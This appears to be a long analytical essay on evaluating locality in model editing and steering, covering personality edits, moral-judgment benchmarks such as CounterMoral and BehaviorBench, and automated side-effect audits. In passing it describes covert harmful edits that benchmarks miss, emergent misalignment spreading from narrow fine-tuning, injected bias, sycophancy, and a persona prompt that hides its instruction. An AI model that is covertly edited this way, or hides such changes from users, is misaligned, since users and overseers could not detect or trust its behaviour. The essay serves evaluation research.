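Prompting instructs the model to show the trait, and in-context editing also gives it examples. SERAC and MEND do best on both measures on pre-written text, but they are the two methods that fail in generated text. SERAC could not produce complete sentences because the small second model it uses for edited topics was not capable enough. MEND often produced incoherent answers, and its 29.8% is the figure after Mao and colleagues filtered those out.

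Even that figure overstates how well MEND worked. A model that ignored every edit would give the same answer whichever of the three traits was requested, so the classifier would find the requested trait in exactly one case out of three. MEND's low drawdown on Llama 2 thus comes from an edit that hardly worked. High drawdown doesn't show that an edit worked, either. On GPT-J, an older model without chat training, prompting had a drawdown of 12.23 and a trait accuracy of 34.5%, so it changed answers on other topics while accuracy on the edited topic was near chance.

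### Why pre-written and generated text disagree

CounterFact relies on the fifth assumption listed above, that token probabilities can stand in for behavior. This is reasonably safe when the answer is a word or two, but it fails at the length of the opinions in PersonalityEdit, which average about 42 tokens.

The software scores a pre-written opinion by teacher forcing. It gives the model the question and the opinion's text so far, records how probable the opinion's next token is, and repeats this for each token that follows. In the sentence about the overwhelming hype around Coldplay, once the model has been given everything up to "make me feel a little", "overwhelmed" is a likely next word even if the model would never have started such a sentence. Liu, Xu and colleagues point to the same effect in factual answers, where "Institute of Technology" is likely to follow "Massachusetts" whatever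 the question was.

When a model writes its own answer, it continues from any errors it has made. If it had a 2% chance of error at each token, it would get through 42 tokens without an error only 43% of the time. Under teacher forcing, an error affects the score at only one token, because the model predicts the next token from the reference text. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) gives this as one reason why editing methods do well under teacher forcing and much worse in free generation. SERAC and MEND are especially prone to this gap because their training adjusts the same probabilities that the metric uses. Mao and colleagues give this explanation for the high scores, and doubt that edit success and drawdown are reliable for opinion text.

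Yang and colleagues measured how much such scoring inflates results for facts. Under the usual procedure, the editing methods they tested succeeded about 96% of the time. When the edited models wrote freely and a judge read the answers, the average success rate fell to 38.5% on questions that one Llama 2 model had originally got wrong. Many models gave the right answer but then kept writing. One named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first Nobel laureate in physics and went on repeating his name. The repetition doesn't affect the score under the usual procedure, which cuts the text off at the length of the correct answer.

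Tests that use teacher forcing and tests that use freely written answers do not always conflict. *KLOD* (2026), which still uses teacher forcing as its main protocol, repeated part of its evaluation with freely written answers after 3,000 CounterFact edits, and its main conclusions held. But it did not repeat the locality test. PersonalityEdit also does not test locality in generated text, since its measures for generated text all concern the edited topic and only the likelihood-based drawdown covers other topics. A direct test would have the model write about Arras before and after the Coldplay edit and check whether the later answers sound more neurotic.

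### Is neuroticism about Coldplay a trait?

An edit could pass all of these tests by making the model express anxiety about Coldplay in fluent English while leaving its answers on the other 1,999 topics unchanged. Such an edit probably would not make the model more neurotic.

Most of this literature measures a disposition as an average over many prompts. If the prompts cover the 2,000 topics equally and the scale runs from 0 to 100, an edit that moved the Coldplay answers from the bottom of the scale to the top would raise the average by 0.05 points, which no judge could detect. We ordinarily say that someone who is anxious only about flying has a fear of flying, and reserve "neurotic" for people who worry in many areas of life. The Coldplay edit similarly seems more like an opinion, or perhaps a mood attached to a subject, than a disposition.

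*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also supports the distinction. It tests steering vectors on many kinds of behavior and finds that they shift traits such as neuroticism fairly easily but cannot supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person, such as Marie Curie. The paper suggests that a trait changes how a model speaks on any topic. If so, an edit to a trait would naturally spread across topics, and PersonalityEdit counts that spread as damage.

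We can put a number on the damage. Imagine a developer who does want a model to sound neurotic on every topic, and an edit that raises the share of neurotic-sounding answers from 20% to 80%. The divergence between those two splits is

$$0.2\,\ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} + 0.8\,\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 0.83$$

Sorting answers into neurotic and not neurotic discards information, which can never increase a KL divergence. The drawdown over the full answers is therefore at least 0.83 for this successful edit. A failed edit that left the model unchanged would get zero, the best possible score. If the developer objected that all topics are in scope, O would be empty and there would be nothing to average over.

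Later work on the same data dropped the topic limit. In *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to recognize the three traits in a model's activations, then pushed the activations across the classifier's boundary at each token the model wrote. The push depends on the target trait but not on the topic. In one example, the user asks for an extraverted opinion of Murano, the Venetian island of glassmakers, and the edited model gives an anxious one, with sighs and shudders.

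Ju and colleagues did not test whether other topics stayed the same, a test that would have made no sense for such an edit. They checked for side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. The score of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 chat model fell from 64.8% to between 63.2% and 63.5%, depending on the trait. A test like this can show that an edit has not made a model much worse at exams, but not whether the model has also become less honest or more inclined to flatter.

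The results for MEND show how an average score can mislead. Each test asked for one trait in the prompt and edited the model toward another, which gives six combinations. On Llama 2, MEND succeeded in 97% and 94% of cases for the two combinations where the edit was toward extraversion, and in none for the other four. The average was 31.8%, close to the one-third that a model would get if it always sounded extraverted.

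### Dispositions that do have a boundary

People often want a model's disposition to apply to only one topic, so such limits are not only an artifact of these benchmarks. A bank might want a formal tone for complaints and nowhere else. A pharmacy might want its assistant to be cautious about doses but relaxed about opening hours. If an edit meant to add caution about doses also made the assistant cautious about opening hours, that would be a side effect.

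Models' dispositions vary by subject. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) measured how far models steer users toward the models' own views while supposedly giving neutral advice. The models steered users most on moral scenarios and least on public policy, and this order was stable across models. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested nine large models, which took definite positions on scientific topics but tended to mirror the user on contested ones such as euthanasia and veganism. A single average for sycophancy would conceal this difference. A developer who wanted to stop the mirroring on euthanasia could reasonably want the answers on science to stay exactly the same.

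For an edit like that, the ConvSent notion of locality works as intended. The developer states the boundary, the original model supplies the reference, and KL divergence measures the change. If the divergence over full answers averages d on some set of prompts, Pinsker's inequality implies that the average score for any disposition, on a scale from 0 to 1, moved by at most √(d/2) on those prompts. The limit applies even to dispositions that nobody thought to test. A drawdown of 0.02 limits the movement to 0.1, and a drawdown of zero rules out any movement. The limit is not useful for large drawdowns, such as MEND's 2.149 on ConvSent, where it is above 1. It also covers only the kinds of prompts in the sample.

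Newer methods enforce such boundaries much as SERAC does. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) adds a second vector and compares it with the model's activations on each prompt. If the two are similar enough, the software applies the steering vector for refusal to every token of the answer. Otherwise it leaves the model unchanged, so the drawdown on those prompts is again zero by design. The paper reports that the method is very sensitive to its settings, and a badly placed threshold would cause the same kinds of errors as SERAC's classifier.

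The boundary of an edit can also fall within a single answer. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) lets steering strength vary with the context. In one test, a model must show one behavior in the first field of a structured record, show a different one in the second, and copy a given document exactly in a third. The model could do this with variable-strength steering but not with fixed-strength steering. Exact match is again a sensible test of locality for the copied field, because the copy has only one correct form. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) combines a language with a behavior in a similar way, and finds that context-adaptive steering keeps the model's intermediate output distributions closer to those of the prompted model.

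Fine-tuning a model on one topic does not guarantee that its behavior will change only on that topic. In emergent misalignment, training a model on bad behavior in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) fine-tuned models on misaligned answers from a single domain and found that the misalignment spread to other domains, most of all for tasks the model had originally learned well.

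Adding a penalty for drawdown during training can help, although it only discourages changes outside the boundary, while a router that works correctly prevents them. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) tested four safeguards, including a penalty on KL divergence from a safe reference model. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke et al.) compared seven ways to stop unwanted behavior from spreading and found that a plain KL penalty on examples of good behavior did better than the more sophisticated methods. It also found a consistent tradeoff between keeping the good behavior and learning the new skill.

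Confining an edit to one topic requires a boundary that someone can state and a classifier can recognize. "About bananas" meets that requirement, but "on contested topics" is harder, and the relevant boundary may not be the topic at all. In the 2026 study of persuasion, models that had held a position on abortion or the death penalty when asked directly, or had been inconsistent, mostly gave way when the user argued with them instead. A router based only on topic would treat the direct question and the argument the same way.

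## Moral judgments edited as if they were facts

A moral judgment looks easier to edit locally than a personality trait, because a judgment about one action fits the three-part format of a fact. Two benchmarks use this format, with opposite results for locality. On CounterMoral, editing one judgment leaves neighboring judgments almost unchanged, but on BehaviorBench, a single edit can shift a model's answers across a whole collection of moral scenarios.

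### From fact triples to moral triples

*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) replaces the subject, relation and object of a fact with an action, a verb phrase and a judgment. One edit changes the judgment of cheating on an exam from "dishonesty" to "creativity". Another makes keeping promises a sign of "self-rigidity" rather than "reliability". The new judgments are deliberately odd, like the new objects in CounterFact. Ripa and Davies reason that language models already give fairly ethical answers, so a method that can move them to an unconventional judgment should also work for the changes developers would want.

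GPT-4 wrote most of the dataset, which has more than 1,200 edits and covers four ethical theories. Deontology judges actions by rules, utilitarianism by their effect on everyone's well-being, virtue ethics by the character they express, and care ethics by how they respond to the needs of people in particular relationships. For each theory, GPT-4 listed 30 broad actions, such as telling the truth, and then ten more specific versions of each, such as being transparent in business dealings.

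Every edit comes with ten rewordings of the action, ten rewordings of the verb phrase and ten neighborhood prompts. In the example that Ripa and Davies gave GPT-4 to imitate, stealing from a store changes from "criminal activity" to "social rebellion". The neighborhood prompts include ones about financial fraud, tax evasion, smuggling and illegal downloads. Ripa and Davies told GPT-4 to choose contexts in which the old judgment would still make sense.

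Neighbors in CounterFact also share the original object, but an edit that moves Gazi University out of Ankara clearly should not move the Turkish Red Crescent. If someone comes to see shoplifting as rebellion, it is much less clear that they should keep exactly the same view of tax evasion.

### When every edit looks perfectly local

Ripa and Davies ran their experiments in 2024, mostly on GPT-2 XL. They first used EasyEdit's agreement metric, which measures whether the edited model's output on each neighborhood prompt matches the original model's. The scores were identical in every comparison, so the metric could not distinguish between methods. The top answer probably stayed the same while the probabilities below it changed, since their next measurement showed small differences for most methods. Ripa and Davies interpret the identical scores as perfect equality between the output distributions,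 which is inconsistent with those differences.

The agreement metric does not always saturate like this. Liu and colleagues, comparing locality metrics on a Llama 3 model, also counted how often the most likely next token stayed the same after 2,000 simultaneous edits. As they weakened the protection of unrelated knowledge, the share fell from 95.4% to 74.1% on CounterFact's neighborhood prompts and from 82.6% to 29.4% on zsRE. CounterMoral's main tests make one edit at a time, which disturbs a model less. Its prompts are also more open-ended. Many words can follow "Cheating on an exam demonstrates", and if the most likely one is "a" both before and after an edit, the two answers match even if the probability of "dishonesty" has changed. Researchers still use all-or-nothing matching. *MuEdit* (2026), a paper from November on editing several kinds of task together, scores locality by whether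 the model's top answer is the one the edit should have preserved.

Ripa and Davies switched to the absolute change in the probability of a judgment word y on a neighborhood prompt x:

$$NS = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\left|\,P_e(y \mid x) - P_{base}(y \mid x)\,\right|$$

They call this the neighborhood score, although a lower score is now better. These are the averages for the specific actions, 300 per theory. The first three columns of numbers give the share of prompts on which the model produced the new judgment.

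| Method | Edited prompt | Reworded verb phrase | Reworded action | Neighborhood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.0005 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.0009 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.0004 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.0000 |
| In-context editing | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.0027 |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It spread the new judgment to rewordings better than any other method, but its neighborhood score was still below 0.001. Ripa and Davies call the scores excellent and say they look promising at first glance, but warn that their prompts and their measure of locality were limited. They recommend a fuller test of locality in future work.

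### How a judgment can double in probability and still score near zero

Their caution is justified, because the change in a probability can't exceed the larger of its values before and after the edit. If a model gives a word a probability below 0.001 both times, the score on that prompt is below 0.001, whatever else the edit changed.

The numbers in this table are invented. They show four possible outcomes for the prompt "Lying to a customer demonstrates" after someone edits a model's judgment on cheating in exams.

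| Change | Before | After | Ratio | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "creativity" doubles | 0.0004 | 0.0008 | 2 | 0.0004 |
| "creativity" rises fivefold | 0.0004 | 0.0020 | 5 | 0.0016 |
| "dishonesty" drops to a quarter | 0.0020 | 0.0005 | 0.25 | 0.0015 |
| "a" becomes slightly less likely | 0.3000 | 0.2900 | 0.97 | 0.0100 |

The doubling in the first row gives exactly ROME's average score. If the changes in the second and third rows happened together, the model would go from a five-to-one preference for "dishonesty" to a four-to-one preference for "creativity". CounterFact's old comparison of two words would catch this reversal, but CounterMoral's score would be at most 0.0016, better than the average for in-context editing. The change to "a" has no moral meaning, but it is by far the largest in absolute terms.

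KL divergence over the whole vocabulary would not help much, because it weights each word by its original probability. For the reversal, it is about 0.002, assuming that all other words keep their relative probabilities. Over just the two judgment words, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to one, it is about 0.93. So a measure that worked well for whole opinions about bananas can miss a reversed judgment when applied to a single next token. A question that forces the model to choose between the two judgments would avoid the problem.

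The neighborhood scores may mainly reflect how probable the judgment words were before editing, although Ripa and Davies did not test that explanation. They subtracted the probability of the new judgment from that of the old one in the unedited model. The difference was largest for utilitarianism, small for deontology, and close to zero for care ethics and virtue ethics. They conclude that the model found both words about equally likely in the last two theories, but the difference would also be close to zero if both words were rare, even if one were five times as likely as the other. The neighborhood scores follow almost the same order, as we would expect if that explanation is right. For in-context editing they were 0.0074 for utilitarianism, 0.0029 for deontology, 0.0005 for virtue ethics and 0.0000 for care ethics.

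The averages may also hide a few large changes. In-context editing had a standard deviation of 0.02, more than seven times its mean. Both figures would be the same if about 2% of the measurements had moved by 15 percentage points and the rest had not moved at all.

The formula also leaves unclear which word's probability the score measures, and the choice matters. Suppose an edit leaked so badly that "creativity" became the model's most likely description of lying to customers. The probability of "creativity" would jump, but the probability of "dishonesty" could fall by at most 0.002, its value before the edit. The agreement metric would catch a leak that large, because the top answer would change. Still, a perfect result for five such different methods could mean either that all of them were local or that the test could not detect the damage. Testing an edit known to leak would distinguish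 these explanations, but Ripa and Davies did not report one. Even 300 simultaneous edits with MEMIT produced an average score of only 0.0013.

### A changed value or a changed phrase

ROME's edits held for 79% of the prompts with a reworded verb phrase, such as "cheating showcases", but for only 27% of those with a reworded action, such as "bending the rules during an exam". Ripa and Davies attribute the gap to ROME storing the new judgment under a key computed from the original action phrase, which is missing when the action is reworded.

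Tests of fact edits are seldom this hard, because nearly every question about the Space Needle, for example, includes its name. An action has no proper name, so rewording it replaces the words that ROME relies on. The low score is therefore partly a sign that the method doesn't suit the task, but it is also evidence about what the edit changed. A person who had changed their mind about cheating would keep the new view however someone described the act. After a ROME edit, the model usually gives the new judgment for one description and not for others, which looks more like an association between a phrase and a word than a change of view.

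LoRA's score of 0.86 on reworded actions is harder to explain away as a link to one phrase. But a model that had only learned to write "creativity" after any mention of exams would pass both rewording tests. Ripa and Davies suggest that LoRA may have succeeded because moral reasoning is more spread out in a model's weights than factual knowledge is. LoRA could also have done better just because it doesn't depend on finding the right key.

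CounterFact assumes that the old and new answers in an edit are rivals. This holds for a building's location, because a building can't be in both Seattle and Paris, so making one answer more likely is a reason to give up the other. Edits to moral judgments also replace an old word with a new one, but both words may apply. Cheating can easily be both dishonest and creative. In the utilitarian part of the moral benchmark, one edit changes the effect of funding wildlife conservation from "protects biodiversity" to "protects tourism", though such funding presumably does both.

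To find out whether an edit changed a model's values, one would test judgments that should follow from the edited one. After the exam edit, for example, one could ask whether the model would still advise a nervous student not to cheat, or whether it thinks the school should punish someone who did. CounterMoral has no such questions, and Ripa and Davies concede that their tests mostly cover simple rewordings. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2025), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked questions that require several steps of reasoning from an edited fact, and most editing methods left the model worse at these than before the edit. This gives some reason to doubt that models will draw the right conclusions from an edited moral judgment.

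### BehaviorBench and the broken constraint

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) also write their edits as triples in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*. Some edits change how a model judges an action, and others change what it would do in a situation. For instance, they ask a model what it would do as a soldier ordered to attack a sniper near civilians. Before the edit, the model says it would throw a grenade. Afterward, it says it would deal with the threat without endangering anyone else.

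Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, has 1,001 scenarios from ten existing datasets, about 100 from each, at three levels of difficulty. The easiest scenarios concern everyday social norms. The middle level has moral questions with fairly clear answers, such as whether to exaggerate your share of a group project. The hardest are dilemmas, including one in which the family of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak has asked the doctor for euthanasia. Each scenario has a label for the better answer, so Huang and colleagues can compute a model's moral accuracy, the share of its answers that match the labels.

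Huang and colleagues adopt the locality requirement from fact editing unchanged, so the edited model must match the original on every input outside the edit scope. Later, they make a single edit, measure moral accuracy across many scenarios, and report as a main finding that the edit can shift it extensively. They write that ROME and a form of fine-tuning produce this shift better than instructions in the prompt do, although under the locality requirement a larger shift makes a method worse.

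Precise changes and broad shifts come from the same kind of edit, made one scenario at a time with the same methods, so a developer who wants only the precise change has no obvious way to prevent the broad one. This weakens the case for applying the constraint only to precise edits, although Huang and colleagues do present the two as different things that editing can do.

The paper shows the shifts in bar charts and gives no sizes in its text, so "extensive" is the best description available. Questions about justice and virtue were the most sensitive to editing and questions about deontology the least, with commonsense morality in between. Whether an edit targeted a judgment or a behavior made no substantial difference. Commercial models, which outsiders can edit only through the prompt, varied a good deal. Those that were newer at the time, such as Claude 3.7 and o3, were better at resisting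 edits toward worse behavior, but they are now well out of date.

Moral accuracy is an indirect measure of locality. On a set of 100 scenarios, the edited scenario can change accuracy by at most one percentage point, so any larger shift must involve scenarios that the constraint protects. But accuracy measures only the net effect of an edit. If 12 answers went from right to wrong and 9 went from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by only 3 points even though 21 answers had changed. The shift in accuracy is a lower limit on the share of changed answers, so accuracy can stay steady even when an edit was not local.

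A change in accuracy also does not necessarily mean that the model's values have changed. Huang and colleagues balanced the labels in their datasets, so a model that called every action acceptable would be right about half the time. An edit that only made one label more likely could lower accuracy from, say, 80% toward 50% without changing the model's values. A fall far below 50% would be stronger evidence of changed values, because the model would have to tell right from wrong and systematically choose wrong. The benchmark's open-ended questions are less prone to this problem because they do not offer a label to repeat.

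### Side-effect tests that could not see the shift

In an appendix, Huang and colleagues check whether the edits damaged the model's other abilities. They edited an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three methods, toward both better and worse behavior, and averaged scores over five edits each. On BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions, the original model scored 62.2% and the edited versions scored between 61.0% and 62.0%. On the factual questions of NaturalQuestions, the original scored 33.0% and the edited versions between 32.7% and 33.6%. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the original scored 85.2% and the edited versions at least 84.4%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the edited versions stayed within 0.2 points of the original's 99.6%, which is surprisingly high for such a small model.

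Huang and colleagues conclude from these results that the edits have few side effects and that users might not notice a harmful edit. The second conclusion is better supported, because the four tests, like the MMLU exam in Ju and colleagues' personality study, measure knowledge or reasoning. A model could keep its scores while its moral answers changed in scenarios nobody had edited. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024), Chen, Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern with social bias. A single biased sentence about gender also raised a model's bias scores for race and religion, while its scores on these tests barely changed.

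The two benchmarks most likely disagree so sharply because they measure change differently. CounterMoral tracks the probability of one judgment word, which may be tiny throughout. BehaviorBench records which answer the model gives, and when two answers are almost equally likely, a small change in probability is enough to reverse the choice. The editing method can't be the whole explanation, since both benchmarks tested ROME. Distance from the edit doesn't explain the disagreement either, because CounterMoral's neighbors were supposed to be close to the edited action, while BehaviorBench covers everything from social manners to euthanasia, so we would expect more change on CounterMoral. The models also differ, since GPT-2 XL had no training as an assistant and most of the models in BehaviorBench did. Neither paper applies both measures to the same edited model, which would show how much of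 the disagreement comes from the metric.

### The same shift as failure and as success

Better measurement would not settle whether the shift was bad. Suppose there are 100 scenarios, and the right judgment depends on honesty in 20 of them. A developer edits the model's judgment on one of these 20. Afterward the model answers 15 of the 20 differently, including the edited one, along with 2 of the other 80.

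If the developer wanted to change only that one judgment, the edit did poorly, because the other 99 scenarios were out of scope and 16 of them changed, a drawdown of 0.16. If the developer wanted to change how much the model cares about honesty, the same edit looks good, because it reached 15 of the 20 scenarios in scope and the drawdown on the remaining 80 is only 0.025. An edit that changed just the one scenario would be perfectly local for the first goal but would miss 95% of the target for the second.

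A good argument for the second reading is that moral judgments rest on reasons, and a reason usually applies to more than one case. If a model stops condemning a lie to a customer because it now gives honesty less weight, it should also condemn a lie to a tax inspector less strongly. Otherwise, the edited model treats similar cases differently without a reason. Researchers who edit facts make a similar demand when they give Prince a new brother and expect the model to name Prince as that brother's sibling. By the same standard, a perfect neighborhood score on CounterMoral might be a bad sign, because it would mean that the model's judgments of similar cases had not changed.

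The same moral judgment can come from different values. Someone might call shoplifting "social rebellion" out of sympathy for people who can't afford food, dislike of large retailers, or disrespect for the law. Sympathy for the poor gives no reason to think better of insider trading, but disrespect for the law might extend to every neighborhood prompt on the list, from forged documents to smuggling. The edit scope therefore depends on the value, even though the triple is the same in each case. CounterMoral treats all ten neighbors as out of scope, which is right only if the edit concerns shoplifting alone.

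### Revising one case alone

Sometimes a developer wants to change one moral judgment and leave the model's related views alone. A model can have sensible values and misapply them. If it said that eating a free sample in a supermarket was theft, the developer would want to correct that judgment without changing its other views on theft. In the euthanasia dilemma, a hospital might want the model to refuse because this patient can't confirm the family's request. The hospital could consistently want the model's answers about a patient who asks for help to die to stay the same. If the edit made the model refuse in that case too, most people would call that a side effect.

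Moral particularists hold that a feature which counts against one action may be irrelevant to another, or even count in its favor. On this view, a moral judgment need not rest on a general principle, so revising it for one case alone is not unusual. A critic who calls a model inconsistent after such an edit assumes that such principles exist.

But even a particularist would not want an edit that applied to only one sentence. The reason for refusing in the doctor's case also applies to a patient in a coma, or to the same patient in a differently worded prompt. A judgment revised for one case still covers every case that is the same in the respects that mattered. On both views, then, the reason for the edit determines its scope, but they disagree about when a reason in one case is also a reason in another.

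Ethical theories also disagree about how far a change in one moral judgment should affect others, which makes CounterMoral's design awkward. As Ripa and Davies describe deontology, a rule of honesty makes any lie wrong whatever its consequences. Someone who accepts the rule can't approve of a single lie without abandoning the rule or adding an exception, and either could change their judgment of other lies. Care ethics gives more weight to particular people and relationships. One of the benchmark's examples is keeping a promise to a friend under difficult circumstances, and a care ethicist could revise that judgment without reconsidering business contracts. CounterMoral assigns every edit to one of the four theories, but it applies the same neighborhood score to all of them and always counts less change as better.

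A benchmark could deal with part of this by attaching a reason to each edit, such as the patient's inability to consent in the euthanasia example. Annotators could then sort the neighboring cases by whether the reason applies, and researchers could report changes in each group separately. Ripa and Davies already suggest crowdsourcing checks of the judgments in their dataset, and the same people could check the neighbors. Moral cases would surely produce more disagreement than facts do. Where annotators were split, nobody could say whether a change was damage, so those cases would have to be left out of the locality score. This might remove only a few prompts for a narrow judgment about consent, but it could remove a large part of the list for a value as broad as honesty.

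## A persona that shows in almost every context

Annotators who disagree about some neighbors of a moral edit can leave those out and score the rest. An edit to a general trait such as agreeableness may leave none to score, depending on how widely the trait shows in the model's answers. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. Their method compares free-form answers from two models without requiring researchers to decide in advance what to look for.

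### How the audit works

The method audits a changed model against the original, using a large set of prompts sorted into contexts, or groups with a similar theme. The Persona dataset from the AI company Anthropic is already sorted into 135 categories, such as agreeableness and interest in science, with 1,000 statements in each. Each model is asked whether it would say a given statement and can answer freely. For prompt sets without ready-made groups, software turns each prompt into a numerical representation and clusters the similar ones. Both models answer the same prompts with the same sampling settings, so a systematic difference between their answers can't come from the prompts.

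For each context, a strong language model then reads 20 answers from each of the two models and describes how they differ in at most 100 words. Pope and colleagues call this description a hypothesis. The hypothesis might fit only those 20 pairs, so an LLM judge tests it on answers to prompts that weren't used to write it. The judge sees the hypothesis and one prompt with one answer, but not which model wrote the answer. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model.

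The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes these ratings. Pick one answer from the original model and one from the changed model at random. If s is the judge's rating, then

$$AUC = \Pr(s_{base} > s_e) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_{base} = s_e)$$

An AUC of 0.5 means the judge does no better than chance, and 1 means that every answer from the original model got a higher rating than every answer from the changed one. Suppose the original model's answers get 80, 70 and 40, and the changed model's get 60, 30 and 20. The original model's answer has the higher rating in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. The AUC measures how easily the judge can tell the models apart, and is a poor guide to whether the difference matters. If the changed model began every answer with "Sure!" and the hypothesis mentioned it, the AUC would be close to 1.

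With a limited number of ratings, a useless hypothesis can score above 0.5 by luck. The audit therefore computes a p-value for each hypothesis, the probability of an AUC at least that high if the ratings had nothing to do with which model wrote the answer. But if all 135 hypotheses in a set were useless, about seven would still pass at the usual 5% level. To control such false discoveries, the audit uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank i for which

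$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{M} \times 0.05$$

Every hypothesis up to that rank counts as validated, and on average no more than about 5% of these should be flukes. Finally, a language model summarizes the validated hypotheses as a list of themes, which get no statistical test of their own.

### Looking for a Hindu among statements about gun rights

To check whether the audit could find a known change, Pope and colleagues instructed a small Gemini 2.5 model to answer like a person with a particular trait or belief, and compared its answers with those of the same model without the instruction. They used 36 such personas, including an interest in music, political conservatism, Hinduism, narcissism and a willingness to defer to experts. For each persona, the prompts came from the other 35 categories, so the audit had to detect the Hindu persona, for example, from answers to prompts about topics such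 as gun rights, wealth or mathematics. They ran the experiment four times with fresh samples.

On average, 34.6 of the 35 contexts produced a validated difference. The mean AUC was 0.94 within the context a hypothesis came from and 0.88 when the judge applied the same hypothesis to answers from other contexts. A description based on answers about gun rights would therefore usually help the judge recognize the changed model in answers about music.

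Another language model checked whether each hypothesis described the persona, since a validated difference could be something else. On average, 65% of the contexts revealed the persona. The checker's judgments matched those of two human raters on 83% and 77% of a sample of 60 hypotheses, and the raters agreed with each other on 77%. One prompt stated that attraction to people of the same gender is natural. The original model's response agreed and cited current science, while the response from the model with the Hindu persona discussed the Vedas and righteous conduct. The hypothesis for that context mentioned a Hindu outlook.

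Individual personas varied widely around the average. A wish to influence the world showed in 88% of the other contexts. Opposition to LGBTQ rights showed in only 10%, probably because the model resisted playing that part. Support for gun rights showed in 46%, and Pope and colleagues think this belief needs prompts closer to the subject to show up.

The figure of 34.6 probably overstates how widely the personas themselves affected the model's responses. The instruction also told the model to speak as if the opinions were its own and not to mention that anyone had asked it to take a perspective. In the example about attraction, the original model added that as an AI it had no personal opinions. A judge could recognize the changed model by its missing disclaimer, whatever the persona was. Giving both models the same instruction, but only one a persona, would show how many of the differences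 depend on the persona. The 65% figure is less open to this objection, because a hypothesis had to describe the particular persona to count.

The result also comes from a single base model and from personas induced by a prompt. A trait produced by a steering vector or fine-tuning might show in fewer contexts, or in more. Pope and colleagues picked the 36 personas because they were concrete enough to show in open-ended text, which favors a high figure. So do the prompts, which all ask the model to react to a statement about someone's beliefs, wishes or character. By contrast, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares models on 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. A Buddhist persona would presumably show less when the model is asked to fix a spreadsheet formula than when it reacts to a statement about wealth.

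### When nothing is out of scope

In fact editing, the locality requirement is that an edit must not change the model's behavior on any input outside the edit scope. This requirement works poorly for a trait that shows in most open-ended answers, even if it doesn't show in all of them. Suppose a developer wants to make a model more agreeable in general, and agreeableness can show in every open-ended answer. Every open-ended prompt is then in scope. A benchmark made up of such prompts has no out-of-scope inputs, so every edit trivially meets the requirement, even one that ruins the model.

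A locality score requires a set of out-of-scope prompts. If these prompts are open-ended, an edit passes only if it doesn't change the responses, which means that it failed to do what the developer wanted. If they are questions that leave no room for agreeableness, such as "What is 17 times 6?", almost any edit passes, including a successful one.

This table uses invented numbers for 100 hypothetical prompts, 70 open-ended and 30 arithmetic. A higher percentage means a more local edit.

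| Edit | Open-ended answers changed | Arithmetic answers changed | Unchanged, open-ended only | Unchanged, arithmetic only | Unchanged, all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kinder | 63 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 10% | 100% | 37% |
| Kinder, but praises bad plans | 63 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 10% | 100% | 37% |
| Kinder, but worse at arithmetic | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 10% | 80% | 31% |

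Sampled answers differ even without an edit, so "changed" has to mean that the model's distribution of answers is different. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) develops a statistical test for such a difference. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why answers often differ even at temperature zero.

On the open-ended prompts, the edit with no effect ranks first and the other three tie for last. On the arithmetic prompts, the edit that made the model worse at arithmetic loses points, but the one that made it praise bad plans gets a full score. That edit scores the same in every column as the one that only made the model kinder, although a developer would care about the difference between these two more than any other in the table.

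Combining the two kinds of prompt doesn't help. If a share q of the prompts is open-ended, and the edit changes a share c of the answers to those and none of the arithmetic, the locality score is

$$L = 1 - qc$$

With c at 0.9, the kinder model scores 37% on a benchmark with 70 open-ended prompts and 73% on one with 30. The edit is the same, so the second score is higher only because that benchmark contains more arithmetic.

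A persona might affect arithmetic slightly more than the table assumes. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told nine models that they had a certain name or favorite color and measured accuracy on 27 tasks, including several sets of mathematics problems. Depending on the model and the kind of detail, this changed accuracy significantly on between 14% and 59% of the tasks. They counted the worst result among twelve names or six colors, so chance probably explains part of that. Still, a sum has a correct answer, so a change from a right answer to a wrong one is damage whatever the model's personality. Arithmetic prompts are useful for the same reason that CounterFact's prompts are, but they test whether the edit harmed the model's abilities.

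The 35% of contexts that did not reveal the persona are a poor out-of-scope set for testing locality, because the answers there had usually changed too. Hypotheses that did not describe the persona still had a mean AUC of 0.90 in their own context, and Pope and colleagues report that they typically described a related but less specific trait. For instance, a model told to be narcissistic might seem merely self-assured, and it's unclear whether that would be a side effect or a weaker expression of the same persona.

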